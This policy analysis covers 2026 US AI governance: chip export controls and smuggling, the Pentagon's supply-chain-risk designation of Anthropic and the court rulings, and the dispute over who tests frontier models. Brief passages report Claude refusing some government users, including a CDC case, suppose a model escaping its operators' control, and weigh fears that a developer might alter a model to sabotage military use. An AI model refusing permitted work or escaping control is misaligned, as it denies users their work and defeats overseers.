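Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American products and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. Opponents reply that Chinese developers lack computing power most, and that China will support its own chipmakers whatever Nvidia sells. The opponents seem to have the stronger argument for frontier models, because developers need the power now and Beijing has shown that it will discourage purchases when that suits its industry. The president made the decision on the sales, and the agencies voted only afterward, when applying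 it to individual sales.

### Megaspeed and the Entity List

Legal sales are only one way that Chinese developers get American chips. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access as others, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export controls.

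Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The Information reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary had shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and the Justice Department is still investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

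BIS can put a suspect company on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a license to send it American goods. In a joint statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Commerce and Justice said that Commerce opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and had agents inspect Megaspeed's sites that June, before Justice took the lead. Yet BIS did not list Megaspeed until November 23, 2026.

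Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. He told CNBC that the Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list the company for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Sources told Curi and Caputo (2026), for *Scoop*, that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room, and that Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against the company. Commerce denied that the confrontation took place. Curi and Caputo found that Commerce had by then not added any company to the blacklist in more than a year.

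Under the rules, Commerce should not have been able to block Megaspeed's addition alone. A committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides on additions by majority vote. If the Treasury took part, the three departments in favor had a majority. If it did not, they could at least have forced a tie, which would have sent the decision to the next level. But the chair comes from Commerce, and the committee's 30 days to vote start when the chair first circulates a proposal, according to the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it. It is not public whether anyone submitted a formal proposal on Megaspeed or appealed. The other departments may have had a remedy and decided against using it while Trump was negotiating with China.

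The president eventually assigned the drafting to officials outside BIS. On November 15, 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bureaus do not usually announce that others wrote their regulations. Eight days later, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List for a "significant risk" of diverting chips, without finding that any had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

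The new rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS set the limit at 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

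The rule's weak point is that it applies only when the exporter has "knowledge" of how the data center will use the chips. A supplier that asks few questions may not know, though the regulations treat willful blindness as knowledge. The House has passed a bill to put remote access under export controls, and senators have proposed requiring Commerce to track chips after sale. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17.

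### Selling and restricting from one department

The Commerce Department also promotes American technology abroad. Its International Trade Administration helps companies find foreign customers, and in July 2025 Trump gave the department a new program to export American AI. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data center equipment, models and applications, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chooses the best after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office. The chosen groups get diplomatic support and access to federal loans and guarantees. They still need any licenses that BIS requires, so Lutnick can end up responsible for both promoting a sale and deciding whether it is safe.

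There is a reasonable case for keeping the two together. Controls work better when the officials who write them understand the market, and a country that buys an American data center is less likely to buy a Chinese one. The exemption in the November rule shows how the aims can fit together, because it lets American cloud companies keep building in Malaysia or Brazil while their foreign competitors need licenses.

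Evidence is mixed on whether salesmanship weakened enforcement. The clearest example is a $7 billion deal under which Oracle would lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. The New York Times reported that when other officials wanted to cancel it, a Lutnick deputy objected that this would stop the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. But most accounts attribute the delay over Megaspeed to fear of reviving the trade war with China, and Trump himself suggested that Lutnick had wanted to avoid a "blow up". A separate export control agency would have faced the same pressure, since its head would also have worked for Trump. It might still have helped, because a director with no sales targets would have had less reason to give in, and Congress would have known whom to question.

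### Models built at home

Chip controls reduce some catastrophic risks. A developer with fewer chips trains weaker models or takes longer, so fewer organizations reach the frontier at once. A thief who copies a model's weights also needs chips to run it for many users. It is hard to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers. CAISI estimated that one leading Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier in 2026, but nobody can observe how far behind it would have been with unlimited chips, or how much Chinese engineers gained from having to work with fewer.

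These export controls do not apply when an American company trains a model in Texas. The company can buy as many chips as it can afford without asking BIS. Nor do the controls apply if its model helps an American customer attack a hospital in Ohio, or escapes its operators' control inside an American data center, because no item has crossed a border. Commerce can use export controls to keep such a model away from foreigners, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026, but they are a poor tool for a danger that is just as great within the United States.

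BIS proposed a rule on September 9, 2024, to carry out the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order, but never finalized it. The rule used the order's thresholds for training runs and computing clusters. A company above either threshold, or planning to cross it within six months, would have had to notify BIS every quarter and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The export control act gives BIS no power over purely domestic activity, so the bureau had to rely on the Defense Production Act, which it already uses to survey other defense-related industries.

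The burden would have been light, and BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Critics worried instead about what the rule might lead to, and about putting the most sensitive details of several competing companies in one government database. The second worry was reasonable, since such a database would be an excellent target for foreign spies. The comment period closed in October 2024, three months before Trump revoked the order, and BIS has never finished the rule.

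The government now treats computing power at home and abroad very differently, as the thresholds show. A cluster would have needed about 50,000 H200s, counting 8-bit operations, to reach the proposed reporting threshold. The November 2026 limit for data centers serving Chinese companies is about one sixty-seventh of that. A cluster at that limit would have to run at full capacity without interruption for more than two years to reach 10^26 operations, the point at which an American training run would have been reportable. BIS may therefore learn about a Chinese company's modest rental in Malaysia but have no right to ask about a training run a hundred times larger in Texas.

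## The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department has no more authority than BIS over a training run in Texas, but it is a very large customer and can set terms in its contracts. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all of the department's contracts for AI services. He did not need a new statute or a public comment period to do this. A developer that wanted the work had to accept the clause or persuade him to make an exception.

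Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military already had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. But Anthropic had always prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick a target and launch a weapon by itself. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and the company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

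Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

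### What a supply-chain risk designation does

A supply-chain risk designation lets officials exclude a supplier from government systems because someone might tamper with its products. Two statutes allow these designations. Congress wrote the first after worrying in 2010 that the global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Hegseth used both statutes against Anthropic, which had to challenge the designations in different courts.

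| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might tamper | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What officials can do | Exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems | Exclude a supplier from an agency's technology contracts and subcontracts |
| Main safeguards | Written finding that milder measures won't do; notice to Congress | The same finding; notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which officials can delay if the need is urgent |
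| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026, by 2–1 |

The department could have stopped buying Claude without either statute, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another supplier. The designation also covers companies that build Claude into products for the military. In his post, Hegseth went further and forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped a company that sold the Pentagon office software from using Claude to answer its other customers' emails.

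Government lawyers later retreated from this. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports their assurances that, under § 3252, contractors could still use Claude for other work, and even as a general tool for writing military software. By then, more than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one of its partners had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

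### The military's case and the company's

The military argues that Congress and the president determine what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier that adds its own limits takes over part of that decision. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that officers would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor during a military operation, also questioned Claude's use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) described the complaint as being about the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

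The department also argued that it could not verify what it was buying. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation. A company that objected to a mission might train the next version to act on that objection.

Anthropic based its case mostly on what Claude could do. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company was describing how its models fail rather than questioning commanders' judgment. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people adequately. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation.

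The military has the stronger argument about who decides, provided that a company remains free to decline the business. Anthropic's point about weapons is partly empirical, so testing could settle that part, and it will weaken if models become reliable enough. More capable models would not weaken its point about surveillance, because they make that problem worse.

The claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product is much weaker. Michael warned in a memorandum that the company could disable Claude mid-operation. But Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and the government dropped the claim that it could during the case. The government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Signing the contract would not have removed that danger, since a company intent on sabotage could also sign. And on March 4, a day after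 Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin suspended both the ban and the § 3252 designation on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing them, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that an American company with a contract dispute was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

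She found that the risk assessment came from Michael, whose job was research and engineering and who was negotiating the contract at the time, although the department's regulations require it to come from the under secretary for intelligence. He finished the four-page assessment on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael told the court that his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganization, but nobody had amended the rule. Energy and Commerce face a similar conflict because they promote AI products that they also have to judge. The conflict was more acute here because the same official was negotiating the contract and assessing the risk.

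The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology in wartime, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, holding in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might change Claude to keep it from doing military work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had said she saw no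 evidence of malice and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference, because "any person" covers an uncooperative supplier more easily than "an adversary" does. The judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Katsas treated the executive's question about the overseas operation as a dispute that left the military unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Lin's account is more convincing on whether Anthropic would corrupt its own model, because it addresses how the military installs and tests Claude. Katsas had the stronger argument about future models, because, as he said at the hearing, the model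 the department needs in three months will be very different from the one it has tested.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

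As of the start of December 2026, the Defense Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the military, while civilian agencies are free to use it. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* quotes lawyers who advise contractors that serve both to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether. The protection for civilian agencies' use may also be narrow. Lin ruled against the agencies because this particular ban was retaliation, but she rejected, as unproven, Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to order such a ban. A later president with a better-documented reason might therefore succeed in imposing one.

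### Who could use Mythos

On April 7, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos and a program that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Many of those agencies had spent March removing its products. Lin had suspended the ban, but Trump had not withdrawn it.

The White House budget office started drawing up procedures that would let agencies use Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cited, and on April 17 senior officials met Amodei to discuss working together. The same reports named the NSA and NASA as early users.

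| Body | What it did about Claude after the ban | Reported as using Mythos in April |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Its parent, the Defense Department, ordered removal within 180 days | Yes |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | Yes |
| Homeland Security, including CISA | Planned firewall blocks for the whole department | Not named |
| Treasury | Ended all use | Not named |
| Energy, including the NNSA | The NNSA paused work that used Claude | Not named |
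| Commerce | Several offices removed it | Not named |
| State | Cancelled its use | Not named |
| Health and Human Services | Moved to disable it | Not named |

The list of users is probably incomplete, since Anthropic also gave access to government partners that Lin did not identify. CAISI, for example, seems to have tested Mythos later in the year. Still, it is strange that the NSA was using Anthropic's most powerful hacking model within weeks of its own department declaring the company an unacceptable risk, while CISA, which helps hospitals and power companies defend themselves, was not among the reported users. CISA's department had planned to block Anthropic's tools.

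Each department's access to Mythos depended on how thoroughly it had obeyed the president's post and how quickly it found a way to work with Anthropic again. No one appears to have weighed which agencies needed the model most. The NSA's classified cyber tests then gave it a formal role in deciding how to handle such models, while officials were still arguing over who should do the testing.

### What the dispute means for voluntary testing

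Pre-deployment testing depends on developers choosing to hand over their models, and the government had just penalized one of the most willing developers over a disagreement. Anthropic still briefed officials on Mythos while suing their departments, and by May it had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. This suggests that a contract dispute won't necessarily end testing. However, Anthropic had a court order protecting it and a product that officials badly wanted, and a smaller developer might have neither.

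The NNSA issued stop-work orders to Anthropic in the first days of March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It is unclear whether the orders covered the agency's tests of Claude's nuclear knowledge, or how soon any paused work resumed after Judge Lin's ruling on March 26.

A developer could also stay in the program but tell testers less. Testers would struggle to notice, because they rarely know what a developer has left out. Amodei had told the department what Claude could not do safely, which is what a tester would want to know, and Michael then cited the company's public statements as a reason for distrust. In a court brief, 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. CAISI has no influence over what the Defense Department buys, so it cannot promise a company that candor with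 testers will have no consequences elsewhere.

In the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Katsas relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that Claude had refused some government users. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. CAISI tests how well a model's refusals hold up, and failures count against the developer. But after this ruling, a developer that makes its model's refusals harder to get around could be giving the Pentagon a reason to exclude it.

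## The 2026 dispute over who should test frontier models

While Anthropic and the Defense Department were fighting in court, other officials argued over who should test models like Mythos before their release. The Commerce Department already had CAISI. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy from the White House, wanted a large new testing center among the intelligence agencies. A third group of officials thought almost any regulation would slow American developers. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way fight that left the government without a policy for weeks.

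Much of this account comes from reporters' anonymous sources, some of whom presumably wanted their own side to look good. The table shows which events are on the public record.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos | Company announcement |
| About April | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invites two White House officials to help manage CAISI | Unnamed Commerce official |
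| Early May | The National Cyber Director proposes a testing center under the Director of National Intelligence | Press reports |
| May 5–8 | CAISI announces testing agreements, then takes the page down | Public, but the reason comes from unnamed sources |
| May 21 | Trump cancels the signing of an executive order | Public, with a reason from Trump |
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published order |
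| By June 9 | Administration officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its reports | Unnamed sources |
| June 26 | Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to let CAISI publish | Published letter |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Trump's public post |
| By October 12 | The White House plans to take three CAISI officials under its direction | Unnamed White House official |
| By November 8 | CAISI officials informally answer to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

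### From Mythos to a signed order

Mythos alarmed national security officials because it could find and exploit software flaws without much human help. The Next Web reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. The officials concluded that intelligence agencies, rather than a civilian standards body, should examine such models before release.

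In early May, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross proposed putting an evaluation center in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected that this would drive companies away from voluntary testing. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) recounts that one of The Washington Post's sources called the conflict a "knife fight".

The disagreement soon became public. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying a process for future models "just like an FDA drug". This comparison sounded like a licensing system, because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe and effective. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, quickly played down the remark. Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy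 to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on Tuesday, May 5, but the web page announcing them was gone by Friday. A source told Axios that CAISI's staff were told to remove it but not why, and the Post's sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. Several news outlets had already covered the agreements, so removing the page hid very little. But neither the White House nor Commerce would say on the record whether the program was continuing, so a company that had signed that week could reasonably have wondered whether it still had a deal.

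Officials were meanwhile drafting an executive order. Axios obtained a draft that, according to The Next Web, would have set up pre-release safety evaluations, given CAISI a formal mandate and created reporting requirements for companies building the most powerful systems. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model. The tech industry's allies in the administration lobbied against the order, arguing that it would repeat Biden's approach.

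Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute. *The White House Unblocks AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) quotes him as saying the order "could've been a blocker" to American AI development. Twelve days after the cancellation, he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the access period to 30 days, kept access voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

None of the three sides got everything it wanted. The Wall Street Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But Trump gave the classified cyber testing to the NSA, through the secretary of defense, rather than to the center Cairncross wanted under the intelligence director. The opponents of regulation got a shorter review and the ban on licensing but had to accept a review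 process. Commerce probably did worst. CAISI's role still rested on the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, and some officials complained to the Journal that Trump had assigned a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

### The case for civilian testing

Commerce mainly argued that developers would trust NIST with their models more than they would trust an intelligence agency, which matters because testing is voluntary. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw not be fixed.

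Commerce officials warned that other countries would see testing by intelligence agencies as weaponized. A foreign customer, such as a German hospital, might well hesitate to choose a model that US intelligence agencies had tested before its release, even if they had not altered it.

A civilian center can also publish its methods and results, so outside researchers can check the methods and businesses can use the results to choose a model. Frontier models raise questions well beyond hacking. Uren thinks the intelligence agencies should take part in testing but not be in charge of it, because no single agency has all the necessary expertise and biological and chemical weapons are not the NSA's specialty.

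The argument about foreign customers seems stronger than the one about American developers. Anthropic let the NNSA question Claude in a top secret environment in 2024, and the companies that signed with CAISI in May accepted classified testing, so developers are evidently willing to deal with security agencies. But they seem to like having a civilian office between them and those agencies. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the same week that Trump signed his order.

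### The case for the intelligence agencies

To judge whether a model is dangerous, testers need to know what attackers can do without it. The intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to get into power grids, what tools they use and where they get stuck. A model that gets those groups past the point where they are stuck is a serious problem, but one that repeats what they already know may not be. CAISI can't learn this from public information. When it tested o1 in 2024, it needed specialists from the NSA and CISA to explain how realistic its hacking puzzles were.

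Secrecy can also be an advantage, because a detailed report on which systems a model attacks best would help attackers choose their model and their targets. Agencies that handle classified material every day are better equipped to protect such results, and perhaps the model's weights. They also employ some of the government's best hackers, whom CAISI would struggle to recruit.

This is a good case for involving the NSA, but a weaker one for the center Cairncross proposed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence mainly coordinates other agencies, so it would have had to borrow the NSA's hackers or hire its own, and then build the equipment and relationships with developers that CAISI already had.

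### The case for a light touch

Those who wanted little or no review worried that a voluntary test would not stay voluntary, and that officials could end up with a licensing system Congress never voted for. If most developers gave the government 90 days with each new model, a company that released one without waiting would look reckless. Its customers might ask why it hadn't waited, and a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly ask if something went wrong. The government is also a large customer, and in February it had shown with Anthropic how it might treat a company that refused a request.

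CAISI estimated in May that one leading Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier. A 90-day review would equal more than a third of that lead, but a developer would lose less time than that because it can work on its next model while it waits.

Sacks added that American developers were not the main danger. He predicted in May that Chinese models and others would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and wanted the government to use that time to strengthen its own systems. He was broadly right about the pace. By July the Chinese model Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated attack on an undefended company network.

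The weakness of this position is that officials intervened even without an agreed procedure. Commerce's export controls on Mythos and Fable were harsher than a 90-day review and much harder for Anthropic to predict. A tech industry source had told Axios in May that companies did not want to "recreate on the fly" a process for every breakthrough. A short review with known rules may interfere less with a developer than emergency controls do.

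The three arguments can be reconciled, although the officials had more trouble agreeing. The NSA can do the classified testing and CAISI the unclassified testing, each within a firm time limit. The two had already worked together on the 2024 taskforce, but they had no rule for who would decide when they disagreed or who could publish the results.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Its unnamed sources said Cairncross was one of those officials, and that the instruction came amid fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo noted that CAISI was still expected to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz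 Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

A short pause in publishing CAISI reports would have been easy to defend, because the NSA was about to set a classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability and a public report might have revealed roughly where it would fall. But that reason no longer applies once the NSA has set the threshold, and it hardly applies to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A foreign intelligence service can run those models itself to learn what they can do.

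Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI be free to continue its work alongside other agencies and to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He thus presented publication as a way to compete with China, which is a useful argument to make to an administration that wants American AI to win.

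Senator Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, received only a copy. Budd apparently thought the two White House officials were in charge of the matter.

It is unclear how strictly anyone enforced the instruction at first. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart still published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or joint work with the British, or briefly relented after Budd's letter. But in August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

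### CAISI's move toward the White House

On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, which summarized the report, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage CAISI jointly with him. A White House official instead blamed coordination problems with Commerce, and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

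Both accounts could be true. If they are, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI when he proposed a rival center in May, and the June instruction to stop publishing came from one of CAISI's managers.

By November 8 the arrangement seemed looser than the October plan. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, CAISI remained part of NIST, whose director was also CAISI's acting head. An informal arrangement is easy to reverse, but it makes it hard for Congress to find out who gave an order.

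Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress CAISI's findings to please the tech industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but one would be hard to find while CAISI publishes nothing, because outsiders cannot compare a public report with the original results.

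CAISI was not especially independent at the Commerce Department, where it worked under a secretary who also promotes American AI abroad. Moving it to the White House puts it under other political officials instead.

Supporters of the move hope that CAISI will gain influence and perhaps money. The hope of influence is reasonable, since CAISI had only a peripheral role in Commerce's decision to block Anthropic's models. Test results are of little use if they don't reach the people who decide, and an office near the president's advisers could fix that.

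The argument that a new reporting line would bring CAISI more money is weaker, because Congress sets the center's budget of $10 million a year. The president could request more in his next budget wherever CAISI's officials worked. The House bill on CAISI would also keep the center under the commerce secretary, so the White House would be moving its leaders away from the department that the bill's sponsors want to make responsible for it.

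On present evidence the critics have the better case, because the loss of publication has already happened while CAISI's extra influence is still only hoped for. But officials could give CAISI both influence and publication by seeing its results first and still letting it publish an unclassified version by a fixed date.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4. Its leader, Jay Clayton, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, and had been Director of National Intelligence only since July.

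Clayton has three vice chairs, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition. Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. His selection makes some sense because Executive Order 14409 told that office to expand a program for hiring cybersecurity specialists. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the assessment that it was a risk. He now helps lead a group that is supposed to work with AI companies, including Anthropic, which he had been trying to exclude.

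Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent also belong to the group. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, advise from outside government. Intelligence and defense are well represented, and Sacks can argue for light oversight, but the reported list includes nobody from Energy, Health and Human Services, or Commerce, which runs CAISI.

Trump told the group to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the group as building on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies had signed a few days before. Trump called the companies' side of the accord "tremendous self-policing", and by November the administration had not explained how it would check that they were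 keeping their promises. The group is also to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune.

Under its charter, the group is to plan responses to AI-enabled threats while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. Clayton told the Journal that a report on AI's risks and opportunities was due within 120 days, or about February 1, 2027. The report will cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. Recommendations will follow on how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the report will also determine the federal government's responsibility for AI.

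That last item suggests that the spring's central question was still open in October. Trump has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks was co-chairing in May. The administration will therefore have two reports on much the same subject, and Sacks is advising one group and may still be co-chairing the other.

Clayton's role is to coordinate departments, but public accounts of the charter do not make clear whether he could order CAISI to test a particular model, let it publish again, or settle a disagreement between CAISI and the NSA. As intelligence director, he coordinates the NSA but does not command it. He has no authority over Lutnick except what the president delegates to him. Clayton has publicly opposed a slowdown. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more time to evaluate new models, Clayton told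 CNBC that no American should think it a good strategy.

CISA's absence drew the most criticism. The new group has to consult organizations that CISA works with, including hospitals, banks and power companies. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted the omission the day after Trump's announcement. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. Leaving the agency out in October was a noticeable change, because in June Trump had named its director as one of the officials responsible for the classified testing process.

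On November 17, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton with a plan that would again give CISA a role. They urged him to convene CISA, NIST, the national laboratories, AI developers and infrastructure operators. They warned that attackers can now exploit flaws faster than many organizations can respond, since installing a fix across connected systems may take weeks or months. Under their plan, NIST would develop standards for defensive AI tools and methods for measuring how well they work, and CISA would spread those tools among infrastructure operators.

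The senators also asked for a national competition to shorten the time between finding a flaw and protecting against it. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), they called for a plan that would "assign agency responsibilities", set milestones and identify the money and authority required. More than six weeks after Trump created a group to coordinate the agencies, two well-placed senators evidently thought it still needed to decide who should do what. But they were writing about cyber defense and did not propose anyone to test models for biological risk.

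Cairncross left in November, and Clayton temporarily took over his office in addition to his intelligence and AI duties, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Trump is expected to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the permanent director. If the October plan for CAISI still stands, its officials now answer partly to Clayton, so Cairncross's departure would have helped bring about his own proposal to put testing under the intelligence director.

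In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, Sabin (2026) reported that a former CISA official suggested Clayton's extra job could concentrate more authority in the White House. That might help, since fewer officials would be competing for authority if one person holds three jobs. But Clayton also has less time for each job, and a senior administration official told Sabin that he intends to give up the cyber post once the Senate confirms Davies. Another former official complained that constant turnover had left "no cyber leadership team in place".

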